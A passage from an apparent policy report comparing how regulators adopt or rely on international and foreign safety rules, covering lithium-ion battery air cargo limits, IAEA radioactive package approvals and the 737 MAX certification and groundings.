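| 50% | Every cell consumed | 562 °C |
| 40% | Two cells consumed | 404 °C |
| 30% | One cell vented gas, no runaway | 293 °C |
| 20% | One cell vented gas, no runaway | 261 °C |

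This is thin evidence for setting the limit at exactly 30 percent, because the FAA seems to have run only one test at each of the lower levels. PHMSA concedes that other sizes and chemistries may behave differently, although it cites studies of other lithium-ion chemistries that found the same trend. The only other packaging change the FAA tried that stopped the spread was a packet of water above the cells in a 16-cell package.

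### Congress turns the ICAO text into a ceiling

American regulators had tried to tighten the rules before the Dubai crash. In January 2010, the Department of Transportation proposed restrictions on lithium batteries in air cargo that went beyond ICAO's. It estimated the cost at $9.4 million a year. An industry coalition put it at $1.2 billion, more than a hundred times as much, according to *Clouds Lifting Over Lithium Battery Supply Chain Uncertainties* (2012), a newsletter from Wiley Rein, the law firm of the rechargeable battery association.

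Congress sided with the industry. Section 828 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act, which President Obama signed on 14 February 2012, forbids the department from issuing or enforcing any rule on lithium batteries in aircraft that is "more stringent than the requirements of the ICAO Technical Instructions". Other countries can set stricter rules if they notify ICAO of the difference.

The section, as printed in Lion Technology's *FAA Reauthorization Imminent*, allowed two exceptions. The department could keep its existing ban on non-rechargeable batteries in passenger aircraft. It could also go beyond the ICAO rules if a credible report from a government body showed that batteries carried under those rules had substantially contributed to a fire on board. The department could then issue an emergency rule for up to a year. For a permanent rule, it also needed substantial credible evidence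 and had to choose the least disruptive and least expensive change that would fix the problem.

Supporters of the ceiling argued that shippers would avoid a stricter American rule. Several large companies had begun planning to fly products from Asia to Canada or Mexico on foreign airlines and bring them into the United States by lorry, so the same batteries would still have flown, but without being subject to the American rule. Representative John Mica, who wrote the provision, said that shippers in an international industry would find several sets of rules too confusing, according to the Associated Press (2016). Wiley Rein added that the known incidents came from shippers who broke the existing rules, so regulators should concentrate on enforcement. The undeclared batteries on Flight 6 fit this argument fairly well.

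The main argument against the ceiling is that a country with good evidence of a danger has to persuade other governments before it can protect its own passengers. Seventeen governments sat on ICAO's Dangerous Goods Panel, which worked by consensus. The United States had evidence from FAA tests, but section 828 did not let the department act on laboratory results alone. It had to wait for a fire on an aircraft and then for a report that blamed properly shipped batteries. Critics told the Associated Press that meeting this condition was virtually impossible, since fire destroys most of the evidence in a crash.

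The two fatal accidents support the critics. The report on Flight 6 attributed the fire to cargo containing batteries, but some of those batteries were undeclared, so a lawyer could argue that they were not shipped in accordance with the ICAO rules. The Korean report did not rule out flammable liquids as the cause. The American ban on lithium metal batteries is perhaps even better evidence. The government imposed it based on laboratory tests, before ICAO adopted its own ban. If section 828 had been law in 2004, it would have blocked the American ban.

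PHMSA updated its battery rules in August 2014 but did not adopt a proposal to limit where on an aircraft crews could stow lithium batteries. It said in the Federal Register that the final rule was consistent with section 828.

### The 2016 ban and the 30 percent limit

ICAO tightened its rules from January 2013, so that a package of small lithium batteries could avoid full treatment as dangerous goods only if it held no more than eight cells or two batteries. But a shipper could still put many of these packages on one pallet without the standard declaration to the pilot.

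The FAA's results eventually persuaded other governments. Experts on aircraft, batteries and packaging met three times under ICAO in 2014 and 2015. In July 2015, two major aircraft manufacturers warned airlines about the danger and supported a ban on dense shipments of lithium-ion batteries on passenger aircraft. ICAO's airworthiness panel called the risk to these aircraft unacceptable.

The ICAO Council adopted the ban on 22 February 2016, and it took effect on 1 April. ICAO could move this fast because it can issue an addendum partway through a two-year edition when lives are at risk. ICAO (2016) described the ban as an interim measure until it had a performance standard for battery packaging, which it expected by 2018. In March 2019, PHMSA still could not identify general conditions under which passenger aircraft could carry such cargo safely.

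The ban covers batteries shipped on their own, so passengers can still bring their laptops. Cargo aircraft can still carry lithium-ion batteries, under two restrictions that began on the same day as the ban. Batteries shipped on their own must be charged to no more than 30 percent, unless the competent authorities approve a higher level. The exemption for small batteries now covers only one package per consignment. AIN's *ICAO Bans Lithium-ion Battery Shipments by Passenger Airlines* (2016) reported a complaint from the Air Line Pilots Association that bulk shipments on cargo airlines were escaping the safety requirements, and this limit dealt with part of it.

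Most dangerous-goods rules require packaging that contains a hazard or labels that warn people about it. The charge limit makes the battery less dangerous, which helps even if the box breaks or nobody reads the label. The change was fairly modest for manufacturers, who typically shipped batteries at 40 or 50 percent charge, although PHMSA acknowledged that a lower charge might shorten shelf life. But an airline cannot check the charge without opening the box, so it has to trust the shipper.

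The American version of the limit does not apply to batteries packed with or installed in equipment. PHMSA's pending update, HM-215R, would extend the 30 percent limit to certain other lithium batteries and some sodium-ion batteries carried by air.

### Thirty-five months to an American rule

The American ban took effect on 6 March 2019, an implementation lag of 35 months and 5 days. That was roughly twice as long as PHMSA took to adopt the 2021–2022 air edition.

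Section 828 does not explain this delay. In 2012 Congress had made ICAO's rules the maximum for American ones, and ICAO's decision raised that maximum, which freed the department to start work on a matching rule, as the Associated Press noted at the time. But section 828 did not require the department to match ICAO's new rules. In April 2016, Sports Video Group's *Congress, Airlines Tighten Grip on Lithium Ion Battery Rules and Regulations* (2016) reported that the Senate had voted 95 to 3 for a bill that would have written them into American law. Congress did not make ICAO's rules a minimum as well until October 2018, when it gave the department 90 days to conform.

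PHMSA missed the 3 January 2019 deadline by two months, even though it saved time by issuing an interim final rule, which took effect on publication, and inviting comments afterwards. It published the permanent rule on 21 December 2022 (PHMSA, 2022).

In the meantime, airlines protected most passenger flights by choice. Several large carriers had stopped accepting lithium-ion cargo after the manufacturers' warnings in 2015, and American rules let companies follow the ICAO text voluntarily. In January 2016, the FAA advised airlines to assess the risk before carrying batteries. PHMSA found so much compliance that it expected little or no safety benefit from making the passenger ban compulsory. Still, for almost three years, an airline could legally have carried the batteries on a domestic passenger flight.

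A smaller case shows that national regulators can adopt an international permission faster than an international prohibition. From 1 January 2013, ICAO allowed passenger aircraft to carry a single lithium-ion aircraft battery of up to 35 kg as cargo, and PHMSA's adoption of the change took effect the same day. On 7 January, a battery installed in a parked Boeing 787 caught fire in Boston. Nine days later, a battery failure on another 787 forced an emergency landing. ICAO withdrew the cargo permission in February 2013, but PHMSA did not remove it from the American regulations until 2019.

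Congress also ordered an exception to the 2019 ban. With PHMSA's approval, a passenger aircraft can carry up to two replacement batteries for a medical device to a place without daily cargo flights. Patients in these often remote places may not be able to wait for a lorry or a ship.

### Sodium-ion batteries get rules early

Sodium-ion batteries work much like lithium-ion ones and may be cheaper for some uses. Until recently, the UN Model Regulations had no entry for them, and the existing entry for batteries containing sodium covered types that use metallic sodium.

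The UN experts decided to act before sodium-ion batteries became common. They had information that companies planned to mass-produce the batteries by 2023, and tests by a French government institute had found that sodium-ion batteries in thermal runaway released gases similar in amount and type to those from some lithium-ion batteries. The experts created two new UN numbers, UN3551 for the batteries alone and UN3552 for batteries packed with or installed in equipment, and applied much the same rules as for lithium-ion. The 2025–2026 edition of the air transport rules includes them.

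The experts could act early largely because, after years of work on lithium-ion batteries, they already understood the hazard, knew which test to run and had a set of rules to copy. It probably also helped that few companies had yet built their supply chains around sodium-ion batteries, so a new rule would disrupt less trade than the American proposal of 2010 threatened to.

Applying the lithium-ion rules to sodium-ion batteries may be stricter than necessary in some cases. A sodium-ion battery can be discharged to zero volts without damage, so a manufacturer can ship it with almost none of the energy that makes thermal runaway dangerous. PHMSA recognises this advantage but agrees with the UN experts that the lithium-ion requirements are appropriate for them. The American regulations still lack sodium-ion entries because PHMSA's are part of HM-215R, which is not yet in force.

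## Radioactive packages: one country's approval accepted by others

Governments rely on the shipper's assurances for most dangerous goods, but for highly radioactive material, a regulator examines the package design before anyone uses it. International rules set out how far other countries can rely on that examination. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body linked to the United Nations, first published these rules in 1961 and now issues them as SSR-6.

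The safety record is very good. About three million radioactive packages travel in the United States every year, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes radioactive material transportation rules updates* (2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear material, knows of no death or serious injury from radiation in transport, according to its *Modernizing Package Certification Requirements* (2026). But the United States has been even slower to adopt new editions of the IAEA's transport rules than of the air rules. Eight years after the IAEA published its 2018 edition, neither of the two responsible American agencies seems to have finished adopting it.

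### Stronger packages for more dangerous contents

Under SSR-6's graded approach, more dangerous contents require stronger packages and more approvals. (The security levels proposed for AI model weights are similarly graded.) A smoke detector can travel in an ordinary box with few formalities. Ores and lightly contaminated waste go in industrial packages. Most medical isotopes go in Type A packages, which have to withstand rough handling, such as a fall of up to 1.2 metres, but not a serious accident. The manufacturer can test a Type A design itself, and no government has to approve it unless the contents are fissile, meaning they could sustain a nuclear chain reaction.

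Above a certain quantity, radioactive material needs a Type B package, which must survive a serious accident and needs a regulator's approval. Type B packages carry used reactor fuel and the strong cobalt-60 sources that sterilise medical equipment. Very large quantities sent by air need a Type C package, which must survive a much faster impact and a longer fire.

Whether a shipment needs a Type A or Type B package depends on a limit called A2, the largest amount of a radioactive substance that a Type A package may hold. (A sealed capsule or solid that cannot easily scatter has a separate limit, A1.) The IAEA sets A2 for each substance according to the harm it could do if it escaped. The limit for cobalt-60 is 0.4 terabecquerels, a measure of how many atoms decay each second. For plutonium-239, which is very dangerous to inhale, it is 0.001 terabecquerels, or 400 times less. A shipper can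 choose the right package by comparing the substance's activity with its listed limit, without judging what counts as "highly" radioactive.

### What a Type B package has to survive

The accident tests for a Type B package have fixed figures:

| Test | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Drop | 9 metres onto a flat surface that does not give way |
| Puncture | 1 metre onto an upright steel bar 15 centimetres across |
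| Fire | 30 minutes surrounded by flames at 800 °C |
| Immersion | At least 8 hours under 15 metres of water |

The same specimen goes through the drop, the puncture and then the fire, so the package is already damaged when it burns. Testers must drop it at the angle that will do the most damage. They may use a fresh specimen for the immersion test. Some light packages undergo a crush test instead of the 9-metre drop. A package holding more than 100,000 times A2 must also withstand an hour under 200 metres of water.

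The 9-metre drop test is harsher than its impact speed of about 48 km/h suggests, because the target leaves the package to absorb nearly all the energy. In a real motorway crash, the road, the lorry or the other vehicle would crumple and absorb some of it.

To pass, the package may leak no more than one A2 of its contents in a week (ten for krypton-85), and radiation one metre from its surface must not exceed 10 millisieverts an hour. At this emergency limit, someone standing a metre away for an hour could receive ten times the annual American limit for a member of the public.

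A pass-or-fail test with fixed figures makes another country's approval easier to trust. If a French regulator reports that a cask passed, an engineer in Canada knows how far it fell, what it landed on and how much leakage was allowed. The two countries' regulators don't need to agree on what is "safe enough", since the IAEA's member states settled that when they agreed on the figures. The engineer can also repeat a calculation or ask for the measurements.

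The nuclear industry sees this as a model for reactors, which each country now assesses from the beginning even if another country has already approved the design. Eurasia Review's *Lessons From Transport For Nuclear Reactor Design Harmonization* describes a report by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, which credits the early drafters of the transport rules with agreeing on common numerical criteria. As a result, other countries can easily validate one authority's technical review, and packages need few design changes to satisfy national rules. The association wants cheaper reactor licensing, so it has a reason to play down the differences between reactors and packages. A reactor's safety depends partly on local earthquakes, floods and cooling water, whereas a package must pass the same tests wherever it is going.

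SSR-6 lets a designer use scale models, calculations or results from earlier designs to show that a package meets the test requirements, since dropping and burning a full-size cask is expensive. Someone then has to judge whether a small model deforms like the full-size cask and which impact angle does the most damage. The tests also do not cover every accident. A tunnel fire, for example, can burn for much longer than the half hour used in the fire test. Fixed figures leave regulators less to disagree about, but a second regulator can still have good reasons to look at the file.

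### Approval by one country or by all of them

SSR-6 has two approval routes, unilateral and multilateral. The U or M in a design's type code, B(U) or B(M), shows other countries which one applies.

Under SSR-6, a Type B(U) design needs approval only from the competent authority of the country where the design originates. The designer's application includes drawings, a description of the intended contents, evidence on the tests and a plan for controlling the quality of manufacture. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate with an identification mark that gives the country, a number and the type. Before the first shipment, the sender must make sure that the authority of every country on the route has a copy of the certificate, but does not have to wait for a reply. For large quantities, the sender also notifies those authorities of each shipment, preferably at least seven days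 ahead.

Accepting another country's approval of a radioactive package is close to mutual recognition, but it depends on a common rule, which the trade agreement between the EU and Canada does not require.

A Type B(M) design also starts with a certificate from its country of origin. The designer or sender then needs approval from every country the package will travel through or into, except those it only flies over without a scheduled stop. Each country's authority can do its own full review, or it can validate the original certificate by endorsing it or issuing a supplement. Such validation is often called revalidation. An authority can add conditions or refuse approval, and if any one of them refuses, the package cannot use that route.

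A design needs multilateral approval if, for example, the package must release gas during the journey, its internal pressure exceeds 700 kilopascals (roughly seven times normal air pressure) in ordinary use, or it works only in a narrower temperature range than the standard −40 °C to 38 °C. A cask that becomes brittle at −20 °C may be safe on a trip from Spain to Portugal but not in Finland in January, so it makes sense to consult Finland's regulator. The safety of such packages depends on local conditions or on somebody following special instructions, and the country of origin is poorly placed to vouch for either.

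A package designed for fissile material generally needs multilateral approval even if the design is otherwise B(U), because a mistake could start a chain reaction. This requirement normally covers used reactor fuel. The unilateral route is therefore most useful for cargo such as cobalt-60 sources, and governments have kept a veto over much of the cargo that worries people most.

### A French cask enters the United States

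Suppose a French company has designed a cask for used fuel rods and wants to send some rods in it to an American laboratory for examination. The company first gets a certificate for the design from the French nuclear safety authority. The contents are fissile, so the United States has to approve the design as well.

In the United States, the Department of Transportation, acting through PHMSA, is the competent authority that other governments deal with, and it writes the rules on labelling, preparation and carriage. The NRC's engineers assess Type B and fissile packages, and the NRC certifies American designs. The two agencies set out this division in a 1979 memorandum.

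The company, or the American importer, sends PHMSA the French certificate, the safety analysis and an application for revalidation. PHMSA asks the NRC for a technical review. The NRC's engineers go through the French case and can send questions through PHMSA, for instance about how the fuel rods would behave in the drop. They recommend that PHMSA accept the design, accept it with conditions such as a smaller load, or reject it. If the recommendation is favourable, PHMSA issues an American certificate that refers to the French one. The shipper registers as a user of the package before sending it.

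The laboratory also needs permission to handle the cask. An NRC general licence provides this by letting the agency's licensees use foreign-approved packages that the Department of Transportation has revalidated. The licence applies only to shipments to or from places outside the United States. To use the same cask between two American sites, the laboratory would need an NRC certificate for the design.

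The United States also requires revalidation where SSR-6 would not. Under section 173.473 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a foreign-made Type B package needs it even if the design is B(U) and the contents are not fissile. A French cobalt-60 package with unilateral approval therefore still needs American approval. PHMSA can approve it quickly by relying on the French review, but it can also refuse.

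American designs go through a similar procedure abroad. According to the NRC's 2026 proposal, an NRC certificate is valid only for domestic shipments until a foreign competent authority revalidates it against SSR-6.

### Eight years behind the 2018 edition

When the IAEA publishes a new edition of its regulations, the Department of Transportation and the NRC each have to amend their own, and they try to do it together. RSPA's *Hazardous Materials Regulations; Compatibility With the Regulations of the International Atomic Energy* (2004) gives the dates of the early updates, when the NRC revised its rules at the same time. The dates below are Federal Register publication dates, except for the vote in the last row.

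| IAEA edition | Department of Transportation | NRC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 10 March 1983 | Revised concurrently | About 10 years |
| 1985 | 28 September 1995 | Revised concurrently | About 10 years |
| 1996 | 26 January 2004 | 26 January 2004 | About 8 years |
| 2009 | 11 July 2014 | 12 June 2015 | About 5 and 6 years |
| 2018 | Proposed 12 September 2022 | Proposed 12 September 2022, approved 13 April 2026 | More than 8 years so far |

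The table has no row for the 2012 edition because the NRC left it out of its rule. The NRC was still working on the 2009 edition when the 2012 edition appeared. Including the newer edition would have required significant changes and another round of public comment, according to NRC's *Revisions to Transportation Safety Requirements and Harmonization With International Atomic Energy* (2015). So the NRC finished a rule it knew was out of date and promised to deal with the remaining changes later. PHMSA now faces much the same choice with its late update of the air rules.

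The NRC is closer than the Department of Transportation to finishing its work on the 2018 edition. The Commission voted to publish its final rule on 13 April 2026, according to its secretary's memo, *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026). The rule had not appeared in the Federal Register by 11 May, according to *North American Member News April 2026* (Supko, 2026), a newsletter of the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), an industry association. It is also missing from the NRC's *Effective Dates for Sections of Title 10 of the Code of Federal* (2026), a list that the agency last reviewed on 27 August. The list's newest entry is from June, so it may be incomplete, but there is no sign that the rule has taken effect.

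In September 2022, the Department of Transportation's PHMSA proposed incorporating the 2018 edition by reference (PHMSA, 2022). In March 2024, PHMSA acknowledged that it had "not yet fully harmonized" its regulations with either the 2012 or the 2018 edition. The government's regulatory agenda that spring listed the proposal at the final-rule stage, according to J. J. Keller's *PHMSA Unified Agenda* (2024). No final rule seems to have followed.

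The length of the lag depends on the starting date, because an IAEA edition becomes binding on carriers only after publication, through the UN Model Regulations and the codes for air, sea, road and rail. The Health Physics Society's *IAEA SSR-6 on Safe Transport Published* (2018) reported that the 2018 edition was published on 9 July of that year. By 1 October 2026, the lag had reached more than 98 months from that date, or 69 months from 1 January 2021, when the edition's changes entered the air rules. Even the shorter figure is about twice the time PHMSA needed to adopt the ban on lithium-ion cargo.

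Some of the delay came from the NRC's own schedule. According to its *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), the NRC started work in August 2016, nearly two years before the 2018 edition came out. A draft proposal was ready for signature in October 2020 but was not published until September 2022. The final draft reached the Commission in August 2024 and waited almost 20 months for a vote. Together, the two waits lasted about three and a half years. The NRC probably spent some of the first wait coordinating with PHMSA, since both agencies published their proposals on the same day.

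The technical work does not look large enough to need a decade. The NRC initially identified 14 issues to analyse from the 2012 and 2018 editions together, and its *Compatibility With IAEA Transportation Safety Standards (TS-R-1) and Other Transportation Safety* (2004) lists 11 for its adoption of the 1996 edition. Priority seems to matter more. In the February 2026 calendar, harmonisation has "medium" priority, while a separate rule on approving packages, which follows from a presidential order to reform the agency, has "high" priority. The NRC planned to take that rule from start to final publication in 13 months.

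Canada avoids most of this work by adopting new editions automatically. Its regulations refer to the IAEA text "as amended", according to The Compliance Center, but a new edition takes effect only two years after publication or six months after it is available in both English and French, whichever is later. The 2018 edition could therefore have applied in Canada from July 2020 if the French text was ready in time. The waiting period leaves time to study a new edition and to legislate against a bad provision. This partly answers the objection that a committee abroad could change national law overnight. However, a Canadian who dislikes the text has to persuade the government to act, whereas an American can object before anything changes.

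The American delay has not stopped trade. Companies can already use much of the 2018 edition through the air and sea codes that PHMSA accepts, and transitional provisions in SSR-6 keep many older designs in service. But when the American rules take effect, they will again match an edition that the IAEA has replaced. The IAEA published the next edition in December 2025, after a four-year revision, according to WNTI's *SSR-6 (Rev. 2)* (2025).

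### A faster rule that works only at home

The NRC's high-priority rule shows how departing from the common limits affects whether other countries accept a country's approvals. The agency proposed the rule in July 2026, mainly to make it easier to transport microreactors, which are small enough for a lorry to carry to a remote site or a disaster area. An operator might have to move one soon after switching it off, while the fuel is still highly radioactive. The extra shielding needed to meet the current limit could make the package too heavy for the road.

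The current limit is 0.1 millisieverts an hour at 2 metres from the vehicle. The NRC would allow 0.5 for certain packages if the vehicle carries no other shipper's goods and the licensee coordinates with inspectors in advance. A national laboratory estimated that someone inspecting such a vehicle would receive 0.586 millisieverts. The NRC notes that an inspector could do this about 85 times a year before reaching the limit for radiation workers. An inspector subject to the public limit of 1 millisievert a year would exceed it on the second inspection, so the advance coordination is important.

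SSR-6 has no such allowance, and the NRC concedes that packages relying on the allowance will in effect be limited to domestic use. Even for domestic shipments, the shipper would need a special permit from the Department of Transportation as well as an NRC certificate, because the department's rules contain the old limit.

The same proposal would let a designer replace the physical test requirements with an approved analysis of how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. This may be sensible for a reactor that would be expensive to drop from 9 metres. But a foreign regulator would then have to decide whether American accident statistics apply to its roads, and whether it accepts the same chance of a leak. Those questions are harder than whether a cask leaked after a fire test, and the answers could differ from country to country.

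The proposal would bring NRC rules closer to the IAEA's in one respect, by adopting the agency's published design loads for lifting packages and tying them down. The NRC considers these loads as safe as its own and expects the change to make revalidating foreign packages easier.

### Refusals despite valid approvals

A certificate shows that a regulator accepts the design, but it does not oblige a shipping line to carry the package or a port to let it in. In 1995 the *Pacific Pintail*, a British ship, took highly radioactive waste sealed in glass from France to Japan with the approvals it needed from both countries. Chile ordered the ship out of its 200-mile economic zone. In Japan, the governor of Aomori, where the waste was to be stored, kept the ship out of port for a day while he sought assurances from the national government that his prefecture would not become the permanent dump.

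Commercial refusals attract less attention, but carriers and ports have turned away hospital isotopes and cobalt-60 for sterilising medical equipment, even when the packages met every rule. Refusals were common enough that the IAEA set up an international steering committee on denials of shipment in 2006 and collected reports of cases. Some carriers fear the cargo, and others do not want to train staff for something they rarely carry. Molybdenum-99, which hospitals use to produce an isotope for scans, loses half its radioactivity in about 66 hours, so if a refusal delays a package over a weekend, too little may be left to be useful.

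Harmonisation can help when mismatched paperwork causes the trouble, and PHMSA argued in 2022 that adopting the 2018 edition could reduce delays and interruptions. It would do little to persuade a captain who doesn't want radioactive cargo on the ship. The IAEA's reports cannot show how common either problem is, because they depend on shippers to complain, and a shipper who expects a refusal may use another route instead.

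## Aircraft and medicines: how regulators come to rely on each other's checks

Airliners and medicine factories are much harder to judge by a few fixed tests than packages for radioactive material. A regulator that accepts another country's approval of an aircraft, or its inspection of a factory, therefore relies heavily on the judgement of the people who checked it.

European and American regulators rely on each other's checks of medicines and aircraft, but their experience in the two fields has been very different. The United States signed an agreement with Europe on inspections of medicine factories in 1998 and took 21 years to recognise the inspectors of every EU country. In aviation, Europe relied heavily on American approvals until two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed. European regulators stopped accepting the American approval of that aircraft within two days of the second crash.

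### ICAO standards and filed differences

The main treaty on civil aviation, the Chicago Convention of 1944, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and lets its governing Council adopt standards on subjects such as pilot licences and aircraft design. A standard needs two-thirds of the Council's votes and takes effect unless a majority of member states object, which is a form of tacit acceptance.

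Under Article 38 of the convention, a country that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard, or that keeps a different rule, must notify ICAO immediately. If ICAO amends a standard, a country that does not change its own rules to match has 60 days to say so. ICAO then tells the other members. Countries do not need permission to differ, so the duty discloses differences but does not limit them. It also relies on governments to report their own shortcomings, and a government with too few staff to enforce a standard may also have too few to notice the difference.

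Under Article 33, countries must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's. A Japanese airliner can therefore land in Paris without a French engineer examining its design. But if a French airline wants to register a new type of American aircraft in France, European regulators have to approve the design first.

ICAO has audited its members since 1999 to see whether they can enforce its standards. The auditors look at a country's laws, the staff and training of its aviation authority, and how the authority licenses airlines and deals with safety problems. If they find an immediate risk, ICAO publishes a "significant safety concern". ICAO cannot ground airlines, but other countries can act on the warning. After it raised a concern about Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. These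 audits are good at finding authorities that barely function, but they are little help in judging whether a well-staffed authority examined a particular aircraft properly.

### One authority certifies and the other validates

The aviation safety agreement between the United States and the EU, in force since May 2011, goes much further than the convention. The authority in the manufacturer's home country certifies a new design, and the other side's authority validates it. For a Boeing aircraft, the American FAA certifies the design and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validates it. For an Airbus, they swap roles.

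The certifying authority decides which rules apply and whether the design meets them. The validating authority learns about the design, chooses certain subjects to examine itself, accepts the certifying authority's findings on the rest, and then issues its own approval. For the 737 MAX, EASA concentrated on the main new features it knew of, points where compliance was difficult, and differences between European and American rules, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021).

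This is a sensible way to save work if the validating authority picks the right subjects. It can only do so if someone tells it what is new and what could go wrong.

### What the FAA had delegated

In June 2012, Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX, the fourth generation of an aircraft first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines that affected how it handled, and Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. EASA's flight tests later confirmed that the aircraft needed MCAS to comply fully with the handling rules, but could fly and land safely without it.

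MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down repeatedly.

Like most aviation authorities, the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. After the crashes, it asked a team from NASA, the FAA itself and nine foreign authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA had at first let Boeing accept about 40 percent of the project's certification plans, and more later. These plans set out how the manufacturer will show that it meets the rules. The FAA initially kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, but then delegated those too.

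About 1,500 people worked in the part of Boeing that did this checking. The FAA office supervising them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to cover all of Boeing's airliner programmes. The reviewers also found signs that Boeing put undue pressure on employees acting for the FAA. These employees usually had to try to settle questions inside the company before taking them to an FAA engineer.

Meanwhile, MCAS changed. Boeing first designed it for certain high-speed turns, and its engineers didn't think of it as new, partly because Boeing had used a version on a military tanker. During flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds. The safety assessment covered revision C of the software requirements, but the low-speed values were added in revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing did not update the assessment because it considered high speed the critical case.

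Information about MCAS was also removed from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA group that assessed training needs was not fully aware of the software. The review team believed closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

One calculation in the safety assessment shows why aircraft approvals are harder to trust than fire tests on a cask. Boeing classed one kind of MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant that its probability could be no higher than 1 in 10 million. But Boeing took credit for a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres at the time. The system itself then only had to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000:

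10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The reviewers said this was not a standard way to show compliance with the rule. If a foreign regulator had been told only that the design met the 1 in 10 million limit, it would not have known how Boeing reached that conclusion.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds and correct the aircraft's trim after each activation. Both crews that later crashed faced several alarms at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

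### What Europe accepted without a full review

EASA validated the 737-8, the first MAX model, in March 2017, the same month the FAA certified it. Its engineers had looked closely at the new engines, the cockpit displays and the electronically controlled wing spoilers. They had not examined MCAS in the same way because, as EASA put it, nobody had adequately highlighted the system as new or critical. A regulator that sees only the AI evaluations a developer chooses to mention would have much the same problem.

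The lack of information is only part of the explanation. EASA had also looked at the rules on electrical wiring and at how crews handle unreliable airspeed readings, and when it re-examined the aircraft after the crashes, it found problems in both areas. A failure in one bundle of wires could have moved the stabiliser without a command, which the wiring rules should have prevented. Simulator sessions confirmed that the procedure for unreliable airspeed gave pilots too much to do. EASA had therefore missed problems in areas it had chosen to examine, so better notice of MCAS would not necessarily have been enough.

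EASA had also recommended that the certification file include Boeing's analysis of combined failures, but Boeing treated the analysis as an internal document and EASA did not receive it. The analysis might not have revealed the danger anyway, because it considered only one worst-case combination of sensor failures and Boeing did not revise it after adding MCAS.

### The groundings

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with repeated nose-down movements after a false sensor reading. EASA endorsed and published the order the same day. After an accident, regulators normally rely on the country that certified the design to act first, and then follow it.

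On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed about six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia's preliminary report said that the crew had carried out the runaway stabiliser checklist and found that the manual trim wheel did not work.

This time foreign regulators acted before the FAA:

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 11 March | The FAA told other countries that it was reviewing planned changes to MCAS, the sensor signals and training. China ordered its airlines to stop flying the 737-8. |
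| 12 March | EASA suspended all flights of the 737-8 and 737-9 in Europe, including those of foreign airlines. |
| 13 March | Canada banned the aircraft from its airspace. The FAA grounded American aircraft and banned foreign ones from US airspace. |

EASA said that technical evidence pointed to similar causes in the two crashes. It decided, without a finished accident report, that the existing approval no longer justified letting the aircraft fly.

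The ban on foreign airlines was a large step because countries normally accept the airworthiness certificates of visiting aircraft. EASA imposed it through a safety directive that bound foreign companies holding EASA certificates. EASA's *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 (MAX) Aeroplanes* (2021) replaced that directive when the aircraft returned to service.

### Ten weeks between two clearances

In the days after the grounding, EASA set four conditions for letting the aircraft fly again, according to Wings Magazine. It had to understand the two accidents sufficiently, approve and mandate Boeing's design changes, and complete its own wider review of the design. Crews also had to be adequately trained.

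About 20 EASA experts spent about 20 months reviewing the Boeing 737 MAX, according to EASA (2020). They re-examined why the aircraft needed the MCAS flight control software, then looked for other faults that could push the nose down. They audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight control computer, and EASA pilots flew many of the failure cases themselves.

The FAA cleared the aircraft on 18 November 2020. Six days later, EASA published its own proposed conditions and gave the public 28 days to comment. It cleared the aircraft on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. China, which had grounded the aircraft first, did not publish its conditions until December 2021.

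Europe required the same physical changes to the Boeing 737 MAX as the United States, so the aircraft would have no technical or software differences, according to Engineering News' *European Union aviation regulator has cleared Boeing 737 MAX* (2021). The new software stops any unintended nose-down command that the crew cannot easily correct by hand. Airlines also had to separate wires, update manuals, train every crew and fly each aircraft once without passengers.

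EASA's requirements differed from the FAA's in how pilots may use the aircraft. EASA banned a type of high-precision approach because its simulator tests of sensor failures did not fully meet its objective. It also found too little evidence for Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice an autopilot problem within half a second. It allowed for a full second instead, which raised the lowest height at which pilots may use the autopilot. EASA also let crews pull a circuit breaker to stop a false stall warning from shaking the control column, a step the FAA did not include in its procedure.

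EASA's review had more influence than these modest differences between the final rules suggest, because EASA helped to settle the changes that every MAX received. The review also uncovered weaknesses in Boeing's safety assessments that went beyond MCAS.

Other authorities also had to make their own decisions, because FAA actions apply only to airlines under its jurisdiction, as Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Validation* explains. But the British regulator used detailed information from EASA and the FAA, according to Mining Weekly's *Boeing 737 MAX cleared to return to service by European aviation regulators*. Even EASA, which insisted on its full technical independence, relied partly on other authorities' tests for one failure case because the pandemic limited its pilots' access to Boeing's simulator.

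### More scrutiny under the same agreement

The agreement between the United States and the EU stayed in force, and the FAA continued to certify American designs. But according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021), EASA said it would take a more independent role in judging American aircraft, after its involvement in FAA-approved projects had steadily declined under the 2011 arrangement.

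EASA had some leverage because Boeing still needed its approval for new versions of the MAX. It made Boeing agree to develop a more reliable way of measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air for the 737-10, and then to fit it to MAX aircraft already in service. Boeing also had to improve its safety assessments and its analysis of combined failures, and EASA planned to check this work before validating the 737-10. These commitments are stronger evidence of change than a promise of independence, but they cover only one family of aircraft.

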